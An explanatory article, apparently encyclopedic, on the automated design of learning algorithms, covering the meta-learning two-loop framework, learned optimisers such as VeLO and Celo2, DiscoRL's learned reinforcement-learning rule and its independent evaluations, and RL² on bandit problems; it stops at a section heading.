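# Automated design of learning algorithms

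## What does it mean for a machine to design a learning algorithm?

Automated design of learning algorithms is a branch of machine learning in which a computer search, rather than a person, produces the procedure by which another program learns. A learning algorithm uses data or experience to change a model so that the model does better on a task. The model is usually a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. People invented the standard method for adjusting them, gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. People also wrote most of the refinements to it now in use, and most of the rules by which game-playing programs learn from reward. Since the 1980s researchers have tried to automate this work, mostly under the names "meta-learning" and "learning to learn".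 This raises the engineering question of whether the resulting algorithms work better than those people write. It also raises a question of control, because a machine-designed learner can keep changing after its makers have finished with it.

### Solving a task and learning to solve tasks

Computers already produce programs that solve tasks. For example, a computer calculates the parameters of a spam filter from labelled mail. But a person wrote the procedure for calculating them, and the same procedure would produce other classifiers from other mail or from photographs. The goal of automated design is for a machine to design that procedure too.

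Kirsch (2025), in the doctoral dissertation *Automating AI Research*, gives a test for distinguishing a learner from a solver. Take a function that maps a training set of N worked examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a new query x′ to a prediction y′. The function counts as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as N grows. A finished spam filter fails this test because further examples don't change its predictions. An ordinary sorting routine also fails because it doesn't get faster as it sorts more lists. But some sorting procedures pass. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, describe "self-improving" sorters, which use the lists they receive from one unknown source to bring their expected running time within a constant factor of the best possible for that source.

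### The two loops

Researchers usually describe the design process as one loop inside another. The inner loop is a single run of a learning algorithm on a single task. The outer loop is a search that changes the learning algorithm, judging it by the results of its inner loops. In Kirsch's notation, θ stands for the parameters of the model and φ for whatever defines the learning algorithm. The inner loop changes θ while keeping φ fixed, and the outer loop changes φ.

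A candidate is a learning algorithm that the outer loop proposes, and the search space is the set of algorithms it can express. The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate and returns its score. Scores come from the design tasks, which most papers call meta-training tasks. The output of the search is the generated learner. Held-out tasks, called meta-test tasks in the papers, are not used in the search and test whether the generated learner transfers.

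*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that designs loss functions, the formulas that measure a model's error, for image classifiers. The agent trains classifiers with each candidate loss on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled images, and revises the loss based on the results. The final test uses the revised loss to train a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection the agent does not use during its search.

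A much smaller case shows the whole mechanism. Let the model have one parameter θ, and let the loss be ½aθ², where the positive number a sets how steeply the loss climbs on either side of its minimum at θ = 0. The slope at θ is aθ. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a step size η:

θ ← θ − ηaθ = (1 − ηa)θ

Every step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. After k steps, θ is (1 − ηa)ᵏ times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which means η must be positive and smaller than 2/a.

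Suppose the search space is the set of positive values of η, and the design tasks all have a = 2 and differ only in where θ starts. The evaluator runs gradient descent with a candidate η and returns the final loss. The outer loop settles on η = 0.5, because each step then multiplies θ by 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, which solves every design task in one step. On a held-out task with a = 8, the same η multiplies θ by 1 − 0.5 × 8 = −3 at each step. If θ starts at 1, it goes to −3, 9 and −27, and the loss grows ninefold each time.

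| Step size η | Factor per step, a = 2 | Factor per step, a = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −1 (never settles) |
| 0.5 | 0 | −3 (diverges) |

If the design tasks also include a = 8, an outer loop that scores each candidate by its worse factor selects η = 0.2 instead of 0.5. This cuts the error by 40% a step on both kinds of task, but is slower where a = 2. A larger search space would remove that compromise if it included a rule that measures the slope at two points, works out a and divides the slope by it. This rule reaches the minimum at the second step for any value of a. Yet an outer loop that counts steps only on tasks with a = 2 would still select the constant 0.5 over this more general rule, because the constant needs one step on those tasks and the rule needs two.

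Another weakness of the example is that all its tasks share the solution θ = 0. If the search space also included the starting value of θ, the outer loop could set it to zero and solve every task without any learning. Kirsch states that, in general, learning requires something unknown or changing in the tasks. Moving the minimum to a different, undisclosed place in each task would meet this condition.

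Even the search for η can go wrong when the outer loop uses gradient descent. *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for the same problem of tuning a step size on a quadratic loss, the slope of the obvious outer score with respect to η explodes or vanishes. In the example, with a = 2, a start at θ = 1 and 20 inner steps, the slope of the final loss is about −0.00000000015 at η = 0.25 and about 590 million at η = 1.25. An outer loop that starts at the smaller η barely moves, and one that starts at the larger η overshoots far. Wang and colleagues found a score whose slope stays within polynomial bounds, but computing that slope by backpropagation, the standard method, still caused numerical problems. They saw a similar pattern in experiments with more complicated optimisers built from neural networks.

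Gupta and Roughgarden partly answer how well success on the design tasks predicts success on new ones. In their model, tasks come from an unknown distribution, and each algorithm in some class has a loss between 0 and H on each task. The designer samples m tasks and keeps the algorithm with the lowest average loss. If m is at least a constant times (H/ε)²(d + ln(1/δ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen algorithm's expected loss is within 2ε of the lowest in the class. Here d is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how rich the class is; for a finite class it is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of algorithms. They apply the result to choosing the step size of gradient descent, among other problems. The guarantee covers only new tasks from the distribution that supplied the sample, so even a million design tasks with a = 2 would not extend it to tasks with a = 8.

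Goldie and colleagues (2026) found that existing benchmarks for algorithm-discovery agents generally test an algorithm on new data from the same datasets the agent used to develop it, rather than on held-out tasks. In the one-parameter case, this would be equivalent to changing the starting value of θ but keeping a = 2, so η = 0.5 would get a perfect score.

### How it differs from tuning and architecture search

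Most researchers consider choosing η to be only hyperparameter tuning, because a person wrote gradient descent and left the machine one number to choose. Some programs have many such parameters. Gupta and Roughgarden cite CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program whose 221-page parameter manual describes 135 of them. In architecture search, the machine arranges the layers and connections of a neural network, but the network then usually learns by a standard human-written method. In automated model selection, the machine chooses among finished methods. All three belong to automated machine learning, or AutoML. According to Goldie and colleagues, most AutoML fits human-designed solutions to new data, whereas algorithm discovery tries to produce new solutions.

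The border is not sharp. Goldie and colleagues count meta-learning as part of AutoML, and Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, notes that people often call architecture search meta-learning too, since a better architecture makes a better learner. All of these methods use the same two loops but differ in their search space. Kirsch is interested only in spaces large enough to express learning algorithms that go beyond tuned versions of hand-made ones. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, sets a much stricter standard. The learning algorithm must be written in a universal programming language, with instructions that let it modify its own code in any computable way. That standard would exclude most of what is now called meta-learning, including any system whose outer loop stays fixed. Kirsch's criterion is more useful for sorting actual systems, provided one looks at what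 the search produced as well as what the space allowed. For example, an earlier benchmark gave agents complete working code, and they fell back on adjusting hyperparameters.

### Three forms of generated learner

The form closest to the step-size example is a trained update rule. The update rule is the part of a learning algorithm that determines how the model changes after each piece of experience. In the example, it is "subtract η times the slope". Researchers can replace that formula with a small neural network that takes in the slope and outputs the change, and let the outer loop train the network. Kirsch points out that this design is limited because backpropagation, a human-made method, still supplies the slope, so the search doesn't need to find the main learning signal. Other systems train the loss function or, like DiscoRL, an update rule for agents that learn from reward.

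A trained network that learns from its input need not contain anything resembling η. The outer loop trains the network's weights and then freezes them. The network then receives worked examples or rewards as input, and its activations, which are its running internal state, store what it has learned so far. On the one-parameter task, such a network would take in the successive values of θ and the loss and output the next θ to try. Large language models do something comparable, called in-context learning, when a few solved examples in the prompt help them solve a new one.

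The remaining form is program text. Evolutionary search can produce it by copying the better programs with random changes, as AutoML-Zero does, and a language model can produce it by proposing code, receiving a score and proposing again. People can read the result, which Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* helps in analysing an algorithm's behaviour and its implications for safety. But readable code is not necessarily good. On DiscoBench, the 2026 benchmark from Goldie's group, standard human-written code outranked the code from all three language models tested.

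### Early history

The idea of letting a machine choose among algorithms is older than any of these systems. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue University technical report that appeared in print the following year, Rice (1975) posed the general question of how to tell which algorithm in a set will do best on a particular instance of a problem. Practical methods took decades to arrive. SATzilla used the features of a logic puzzle to predict how long each of seven existing solvers would take, then ran the one with the shortest predicted time. It won several medals at a 2007 competition for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Rice's framework already includes a set of candidate algorithms and a way to score them, but people have to supply every algorithm in the set.

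Schmidhuber (1987) moved from choosing learning algorithms to creating them in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. He argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning, and that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. He saw no reason to stop at one level of improvement. His two starting points were Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, and a family of general search methods that included genetic algorithms. He reported that his experiments did not show concrete cases of self-reference, and that the computers of the day were too weak to make such cases likely.

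Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the better ones through random changes and exchanges of code. Schmidhuber, in an account that also claims priority for his work, writes that his thesis applied genetic programming to itself, so that the methods of breeding programs would evolve too, with further levels of evolution above them. A few years later, he turned to neural networks in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*. He observed that hard-wired algorithms computed the weight changes in all earlier networks, and derived a network that could, in principle, run and improve its own weight-change algorithm.

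Interest widened in the 2010s, and in 2019 Clune organised the scattered work into a research programme. He contrasted the "manual" path to general AI, in which people discover dozens or hundreds of components and then somehow combine them, with an AI-generating algorithm that would learn the components itself. This algorithm would automatically search for architectures, learning algorithms and the environments in which to learn. His main argument is historical. In computer vision, researchers first programmed whole systems by hand, then hand-built only the features, and from about 2012 let networks learn those as well, with better results. He adds that Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, has already produced general intelligence.

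Neither argument is conclusive. The vision systems that replaced hand-built features learned by gradient descent, so the precedent shows only that learned features did better when humans wrote the learning algorithm. Evolution proves that the automated path can work, but not how much computation it needs, and Clune himself calls the computation evolution used "unfathomable". He thought the automated path was somewhat more likely to arrive first, though he was highly uncertain, and he expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term.

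He also noted a drawback that is clear from the two loops: once a machine designs the learning algorithm, the researcher has to design the tasks instead. He proposed automating task design too, which was the part of the programme on which he found the least existing research. DiscoGen, a task generator from Goldie and colleagues (2026), partly automates it. DiscoGen can assemble about 99 billion distinct design problems, but it does so by recombining datasets and code modules that people chose, and 97 billion of the problems come from a single domain, in which several agents learn from reward together.

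## How can an update rule be trained instead of written?

An outer loop can train an update rule by gradient descent, much as people train any other neural network. The loop adjusts the rule's parameters to reduce the loss that a model reaches after the rule has trained it, perhaps for thousands of steps. Researchers have trained two main kinds of rule this way. Learned optimisers replace the formula that turns gradients into weight changes. Learned rules for reinforcement learning also determine what an agent should predict and which of its actions deserve credit.

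### The slope of a whole training run

Let θ₀ be the model's starting weights and θ_T its weights after T steps. At each step the rule, with parameters φ, takes in the slope gₜ of the loss and usually some running record sₜ, such as an average of recent slopes. It returns a change to the weights:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − u(gₜ, sₜ; φ)

The outer loop looks for the φ that gives the lowest final loss L(θ_T), averaged over the design tasks. In many designs, u is a small network run separately for each weight. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard example with three layers. For each weight, it takes in the slope and some running averages, and outputs a direction d and a magnitude m. The weight then moves by 0.001 × d × exp(0.001 × m). A model with a million weights needs a million runs per step, but every run uses the same network,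 so a rule trained on a tiny model can also train a large one.

To find the slope of L(θ_T) with respect to φ, write one step as θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, φ), counting the running record as part of θ. The rule's parameters affect θₜ₊₁ directly, because the rule computes the current step, and indirectly, because the same rule produced θₜ. The chain rule adds the two effects:

dθₜ₊₁/dφ = Aₜ · dθₜ/dφ + Bₜ

Aₜ is the derivative of F with respect to θ, and Bₜ is its derivative with respect to φ, both at step t. The starting weights do not depend on φ, so dθ₀/dφ = 0. After three steps, substitution gives

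dθ₃/dφ = B₂ + A₂B₁ + A₂A₁B₀

Each step contributes its own B, multiplied by the A of every later step. Multiplying the whole sum by the slope of the loss at the end gives the meta-gradient:

dL(θ_T)/dφ = ∇L(θ_T) · Σₜ (A_{T−1} ⋯ Aₜ₊₁) Bₜ

The term for step t measures how much a small change in the rule at that step would change the final loss by altering the weights at that step and, through them, the rest of the run. For plain gradient descent, A is I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the one-parameter example, A was 1 − ηa.

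Backpropagation evaluates this sum from the last step to the first, so the computer has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every step. One copy of a language model with 124 million weights, at four bytes each, takes about half a gigabyte. A run of 1,000 steps would therefore need about 500 gigabytes for the weights alone. Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory needed by storing only some of the steps and recomputing the others, but this takes more computing time.

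The products of A cause a different problem. If each A stretches a change by a factor of 1.1, a hundred steps multiply it by about 13,800, and if the factor is 0.9, they multiply it by about 0.00003. The early steps of a long run then either dominate the sum or contribute almost nothing to it, as Wang and colleagues proved for step sizes. Huang and colleagues also describe how the rule's errors pile up early in outer training, when the rule is still poor, so the later part of a run often diverges. Diverging runs produce enormous slopes, which distort the running averages of the optimiser training φ, and the distortion can remain after the runs stop diverging.

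### Short windows and random nudges

One remedy is to cut the run into windows of, say, 50 steps and to update φ after each window, using only the loss inside it. The calculation treats the weights at the start of each window as fixed, so memory use depends on the length of the window instead of the run. But it ignores any effect, good or bad, that an update to the weights has on the loss in later windows. This error is called truncation bias.

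A model with two weights shows the direction of the bias. Suppose the loss is ½(10x² + y²), which is steep in x and shallow in y, both weights start at 1, and the rule sets a single constant step size. A step size of 0.10 brings x to its minimum in one step and shrinks y by 10% a step. A step size of 0.18 makes x jump back and forth across its minimum, shrinking by 20% a step, but shrinks y by 18% a step.

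| Step size | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.0074 |
| 0.18 | 3.54 | 0.00084 |

An outer loop with a one-step window selects 0.10 over 0.18 because it gives a loss almost nine times lower. With a 20-step window, 0.18 gives the lower loss by about the same factor. Short windows favour rules that make quick gains in the steep directions and neglect the shallow ones, which determine the final loss.

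The choice of runs can introduce a similar bias even when the slopes are exact. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) drew the length of each inner loop on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 2,000 steps, so half of the runs ended before step 450. Every run passes through the early steps, but few reach the late ones. Huang and colleagues argue that such schedules keep using computation on early behaviour that the rule has already learned.

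Evolution strategies avoid differentiating the run at all. The outer loop draws a random nudge ε, trains one model with φ + ε and another with φ − ε, and compares the losses J that they reach. If φ + ε does better, φ moves towards it in proportion to the gap. With P nudges of standard deviation σ, the estimated slope is

g = (1 / 2σ²P) Σᵢ εᵢ [J(φ + εᵢ) − J(φ − εᵢ)]

and φ moves in the direction of −g. Memory use no longer grows with the length of the run, because the computer needs only the resulting losses. The formula estimates the slope of a smoothed score, averaged over many slightly different rules, so a cliff in the score no longer produces an enormous derivative. The drawback is that each update of φ requires many complete training runs and the estimate is noisy.

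Persistent evolution strategies (PES) allow more frequent updates. The program draws a new nudge for each window and keeps the sum of all the nudges since the run began. It multiplies the difference in loss within each window by that sum, so the calculation includes the effect of a nudge in the first window on the loss in the fortieth. This removes the truncation bias with respect to the smoothed score. Moudgil and colleagues used PES with windows of 50 steps, as did Huang and colleagues.

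### Learned optimisers from 2016 to VeLO

Adam is the hand-designed optimiser that learned ones usually have to beat. It divides a running average of each weight's slope by a running measure of that slope's typical size. AdamW, a common variant, also pulls the weights towards zero. Muon, a newer method, treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes its update approximately orthogonal, which strengthens directions that the slopes seldom point in.

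Andrychowicz and colleagues began the current line of learned optimisers in 2016 with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. Later groups arranged recurrent networks in hierarchies, combined them with simpler networks, or used only a simple network for each weight. Moudgil and colleagues attribute the field's slow progress mainly to the fact that learned optimisers often failed on tasks unlike those they were designed on. Lion, an optimiser found by searching over programs, belongs to a different line of work.

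In 2022, Metz and colleagues tried to overcome this with scale. They used evolution strategies to train VeLO, the "versatile learned optimizer", on thousands of tasks. The user specifies how many steps the run will last, and VeLO sets its own step sizes based on that. Its outer loop used 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks). Moudgil and colleagues estimated that this was about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

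VeLO beat Adam on a wide variety of tasks, but an independent test was much less favourable. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) ran it on the MLCommons optimiser benchmark, which VeLO's designers had not chosen. They found that VeLO had a critical setting that users needed to tune for each problem, although it was promoted as having none. It did not reliably find better solutions than its competitors or reduce the training loss faster. Both sets of results can be true if VeLO's advantage was limited to tasks like the thousands used to design it. Moudgil and colleagues' tests fit that explanation, since VeLO failed on models with more than 600 million parameters and stalled at a low score when it trained game-playing agents.

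### Learned optimisers in 2026

Celo2, which Moudgil and colleagues released in February 2026, took 4.5 GPU-hours to train. Its design tasks were four collections of small images, shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours, roughly 650,000 times as many as Celo2, though on different hardware.

The saving came partly from giving the network less to learn. The user sets the step size, and the program rescales the network's output to a standard size, so the outer loop only has to find the pattern of changes across the weights. The program also handles weight matrices as Muon does and uses AdamW for some parameters. With this design, Celo2 trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the tasks used to design it, and outperformed both VeLO and a tuned AdamW. It also matched AdamW at training agents to play Atari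 games.

Huang and colleagues kept the design of Celo2 and changed how the outer loop trains it. Their method, ELO, saves the state at which a run reached its lowest loss and starts many later runs from there, so that more computation goes to the stages where long runs fail. These restarts alone made outer training unstable, so they had the rule begin by imitating a hand-designed optimiser, matching the direction and size of its updates separately, and gradually shifted the weight from imitation to the task loss. Muon was the best optimiser for Celo2 to imitate, while AdamW was best for a simpler network.

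The new version of Celo2, trained for less than seven hours on an H100 (a high-end GPU), beat tuned AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still improved on the original Celo2, but Muon reached the lowest loss. In image classification, the learned optimisers beat AdamW only with much stronger data augmentation, which distorts training images to prevent a model from memorising them.

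These results improve on VeLO, but not entirely because of the learned part. Celo2 performs worse without the components from Muon and AdamW, and ELO's outer training starts by copying one of those optimisers. However, ELO improved Celo2 without changing its design, so better outer training also helps. The largest model in either set of tests is small by the standards of commercial language models, and Muon performed best at that size.

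### What a rule for learning from reward has to settle

A learned optimiser starts from a loss that a person wrote. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, sometimes long after the actions that earned them. No one tells it the correct action, so its update rule has to work out which actions deserve credit. Most hand-written rules use a value function to help with this, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The agent can learn this function by bootstrapping, which means moving its prediction for one moment towards the reward it has just received plus its prediction for the next moment.

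*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an outer loop that searches for a whole update rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The resulting rule, called the Learned Policy Gradient, was developed on simple tasks, such as moving around a grid, but transferred to Atari video games (Gaspard, 2026, *GREMLIN*).

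### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) applies the same idea to much harder design tasks. The rule is a neural network called the meta-network. Each agent it trains has a policy π, which gives the probability of each action, and two sets of predictions, y and z, with no predefined meaning. The predictions in y depend on what the agent observes, and those in z also depend on the action it is considering. The agent's other two outputs, an estimate of each action's value and an auxiliary prediction of its policy, are more conventional.

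One update proceeds as follows. The agent plays for a short stretch. The meta-network takes in the agent's outputs, the rewards and any signal that an episode has ended, working from the last moment back to the first. What it produces for each moment can therefore depend on what happened afterwards. It then outputs a target for each of the three quantities, π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and the agent adjusts its weights to bring its own outputs closer to them:

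loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

D measures the distance between probability distributions, and L_aux covers the two conventional outputs. Suppose an agent jumps and collects a large reward ten moves later. A suitable meta-network would raise the target probability of jumping in that situation. It could also set a target for y that trains the agent to recognize such situations earlier. Because later predictions help determine earlier targets, the search space includes bootstrapping without anyone having to write it in.

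Because the meta-network never receives the screen image or the agent's weights, it can train agents with different kinds of observations, different numbers of actions, or larger networks.

At the start of the outer loop the meta-network is random, and so are its targets. Oh and colleagues trained it with a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all using the same meta-network. The outer loop estimates the effect of φ on the rewards J that the agents go on to earn:

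∇J(φ) ≈ average over agents of (dθ/dφ) · ∇J(θ)

The factor dθ/dφ is the unrolled sum derived above, taken over a window of agent updates. DiscoRL therefore differentiates through learning, whereas VeLO used random nudges. Using a window could, in principle, introduce truncation bias. Oh and colleagues used gradient checkpointing and several other techniques to fit the calculation in memory. According to Gaspard, they replaced each agent after 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, so the meta-network had to work for agents both early and late in training.

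People still designed much of the system, including the agents' architecture, the two conventional outputs, the form of the loss and the whole outer loop. They did not specify the content of the targets or the meaning of y and z.

Oh and colleagues then examined what y and z had come to represent. According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the article, the predictions often spiked shortly before important events, such as a large reward. They also carried information about how random the agent's future choices would be, and they drew on parts of the screen that the policy and the value estimate used less. When the researchers disturbed later predictions, the current targets changed strongly, which shows that the outer loop had learned a form of bootstrapping. The predictions thus seem to contain information that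 a value function does not, although no one can fully explain what each one means.

### Scores, transfer and cost

Oh and colleagues produced two versions of the rule. They trained Disco57 on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, and Disco103 on those games plus ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, higher than that of any published hand-designed rule. The interquartile mean discards the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the performance of a human tester.

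The agents in that test were new, but the games were Disco57's own design tasks. The held-out benchmarks differ between the two versions.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | design tasks; 13.86 | design tasks; similar score |
| ProcGen | held-out; above published methods | design tasks; higher than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | held-out; competitive | held-out; human level |
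| NetHack, a dungeon game | held-out; third on the 2021 competition leaderboard | held-out; higher than Disco57 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | held-out | held-out; close to the best hand-designed agent |

The NetHack result is striking because the agent had no hand-made subtasks or extra game-specific rewards. Disco103's improvement on ProcGen is weak evidence of transfer, because ProcGen had become part of its training. The improvements on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are better evidence that varied design tasks produce a more general rule. But Disco103 also had more agents, 206 against 128, and nearly twice the computation, so comparing the two versions cannot isolate the effect of variety. Oh and colleagues report that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience.

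The outer loop for Disco57 ran for 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores (about 66,000 core-hours), and the one for Disco103 ran for 60 hours on 2,048 cores (about 123,000 core-hours). The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, only three times the length of one ordinary Atari experiment. These runs were short compared with years of human trial and error, but few groups outside large companies have enough compute to repeat them.

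### Independent tests of the released rule

Google DeepMind published Disco103's parameters, so other researchers have tested it in new conditions. Gaspard compared it with DQN, a hand-written method from 2015 that learns the value of each action. The agents were small networks. In the four Atari games they received the console's memory instead of the screen, and each agent trained for only 4 million steps. Gaspard also repeated the discovery procedure on a small scale to train a new rule, GREMLIN, on 16 games generated by random neural networks. The table gives mean scores over five agents.

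| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two of six tasks, and on Seaquest its lead was smaller than the spread between individual DQN agents. The runs were far shorter than those on which DeepMind trained the rule, so they test how well it generalizes rather than replicate the original experiment. GREMLIN improved on the untrained rule in all 26 games that Gaspard tried, including the six above, which confirms that the training procedure works outside DeepMind. However, it scored below DQN on all six human-designed tasks. Gaspard used 225 million agent steps, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57, and could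 not tell from a single run whether the random games or the short training limited the rule's performance.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested how Disco103's internal state affects the way it trains agents. The rule carries this state from one update to the next, so Luo reset it to zero after every update. In Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, the intact rule worked when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. With the resets, it worked only from 1 to 1,000, so the state helps the rule work with small rewards.

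Luo also reversed the effect of the controls halfway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, with an advantage of 0.52 on a normalised measure. But DQN was still learning from a larger store of experience collected before the reversal. When Luo gave both methods stores of equal size, DQN led by 0.09. The learned rule had seemed more adaptable because it kept less outdated data.

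### Several agents that learn at once

DiscoRL's design tasks had one learner each, so the environment did not change in response to an agent's learning. It does change when a teammate is also learning. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (November 2026), Luo and Li tested Disco103 in this setting against MAPPO, a hand-written method for teams.

Luo and Li began by moving Disco103 unchanged into three standard multi-agent games. It earned less than MAPPO over the course of training in all 24 paired runs. In a navigation task it was also well behind after 131,000 steps, but after about a million steps its teams earned an average return of 1.83 to MAPPO's 1.74. This lead is fragile, since one of the two statistical tests gave p = 0.053. Disco103's teams also completed the task less often. Completion requires both agents to stand on their goals at the same time, which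 happened in 68% of episodes for Disco103 and 95% for MAPPO. With partners they had not trained with, the rates were 46% and 95%. Disco103's agents had converged on positions that kept them close to their goals without both reaching them.

A team's score also may not show which agent has learned. Luo and Li paired trained agents with untrained partners to separate the two contributions. In the shorter navigation runs, the return of teams trained with Disco103 rose by 1.07, but with the original untrained partner, the trained agent did slightly worse than it had before training. Almost all of the improvement came from the partner or from behavior that worked only within that pair.

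In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, MAPPO scored 18.5 with its own partner and Disco103 scored 2.8. With ten unfamiliar partners, Disco103 scored 10.0 and MAPPO scored 3.0. Luo and Li attribute this to MAPPO's rigid routines, which led to collisions or blocked movement in 28% of time steps, compared with 13% for Disco103. But their figures also imply that untrained agents scored about 13 with the same unfamiliar partners, so both methods made agents worse at playing with strangers, though Disco103 did so to a lesser extent.

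Disco103's performance also depended heavily on how its partner learned. In a task where two agents fly in formation and one shelters the other from the wind, Luo and Li let the partner learn either from the shared flight or from a separate copy of the environment. Disco103's average score over training was 0.31 in the shared case and −0.44 in the separate one, while MAPPO's barely changed, at about 0.46 and 0.45.

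Luo and Li attribute the result to Disco103 having no term for how its own updates change the partner's next update. Nothing in the outer loop required one, because no environment in its design tasks contained another learner. But MAPPO lacks such a term too, so its absence alone cannot explain the difference between the two systems. They also differ in how they store experience and estimate value, so it is hard to attribute the result to the learned rule alone.

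The obvious remedy is to continue the outer loop with two learning agents. Luo and Li tried this over a single short agent lifetime, but the best of the adapted versions did not match the original rule's average gain with unfamiliar partners in either navigation or Overcooked. Longer training over four lifetimes changed the parameters substantially in all 48 runs, but Luo and Li have not yet tested those rules at scale.

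## Can a trained network itself be the learning algorithm?

DiscoRL's rule changes the weights of a separate agent. A trained network can also be the learner itself, keeping its weights frozen and storing what it learns in its activations. The weights then correspond to φ and the activations to θ, and the inner loop is the network reading the data for one task.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that even least squares, a formula for fitting a line, would count as an in-context learner because it turns a dataset into predictions. Unlike least squares, which a person derived, the network's procedure comes from an outer loop that optimises over many small datasets.

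### A recurrent network that learns to explore

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, applied this idea to learning from reward. Their agent was a recurrent network that received, at every step, the current observation, its previous action, the reward for that action and a signal marking the end of an episode. It kept its hidden state, its memory of earlier steps, throughout each task and reset it before the next. A standard hand-written algorithm trained the weights to maximise the total reward over each task.

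The simplest of their tasks was the bandit, a slot machine with several arms. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and pays nothing otherwise. Take two arms, A and B, and ten pulls, and let the designer draw each arm's probability evenly from between 0 and 1. After w wins and l losses on an arm, the chance that it pays next time is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), so an untried arm has a chance of 1/2. A good player might begin like this:

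| Pull | Arm | Reward | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

On the fourth pull, A still looks better, but trying B once earns more on average over the seven remaining pulls. Staying with A would earn 7 × 0.6 = 4.2. Trying B earns only 0.5 on that pull, but B pays half the time. If it pays, its estimate rises to 0.67 and the player stays with it; otherwise the player goes back to A. The last six pulls then earn an average of 0.633 each, for a total of 4.3. With only two pulls left, trying B would earn 1.13 and staying with A would earn 1.2, so B would no longer be worth trying.

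A network can play this way without changing its weights. It needs four running counts and the number of pulls left, or something equivalent, and it can keep these in its hidden state. The outer loop doesn't need a separate objective for exploration. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the need to explore follows from maximising reward over all the episodes on a task. If the outer loop counted only the reward from the current pull, training would not favour trying B.

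Duan and colleagues compared the trained network with hand-designed strategies on 1,000 new bandits per setting. One of these strategies, the Gittins index, is optimal when play never ends and later rewards count for less. Another, UCB1, favours arms it has seldom tried. The table gives total rewards.

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Gittins | UCB1 | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
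| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 437.8 | 437.1 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

RL² could do slightly better on short runs partly because the published strategies are mostly designed to do well in the very long run. On the longest bandit problems with the most arms, it fell clearly behind. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it then did as well as Gittins. So the network could represent the better algorithm, but the outer loop had failed to find it. The same pattern appeared in random decision problems with ten states and five actions, where RL² beat every hand-designed method over 10 episodes but lost to several of them over 100.

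### Fitting a network to a prior

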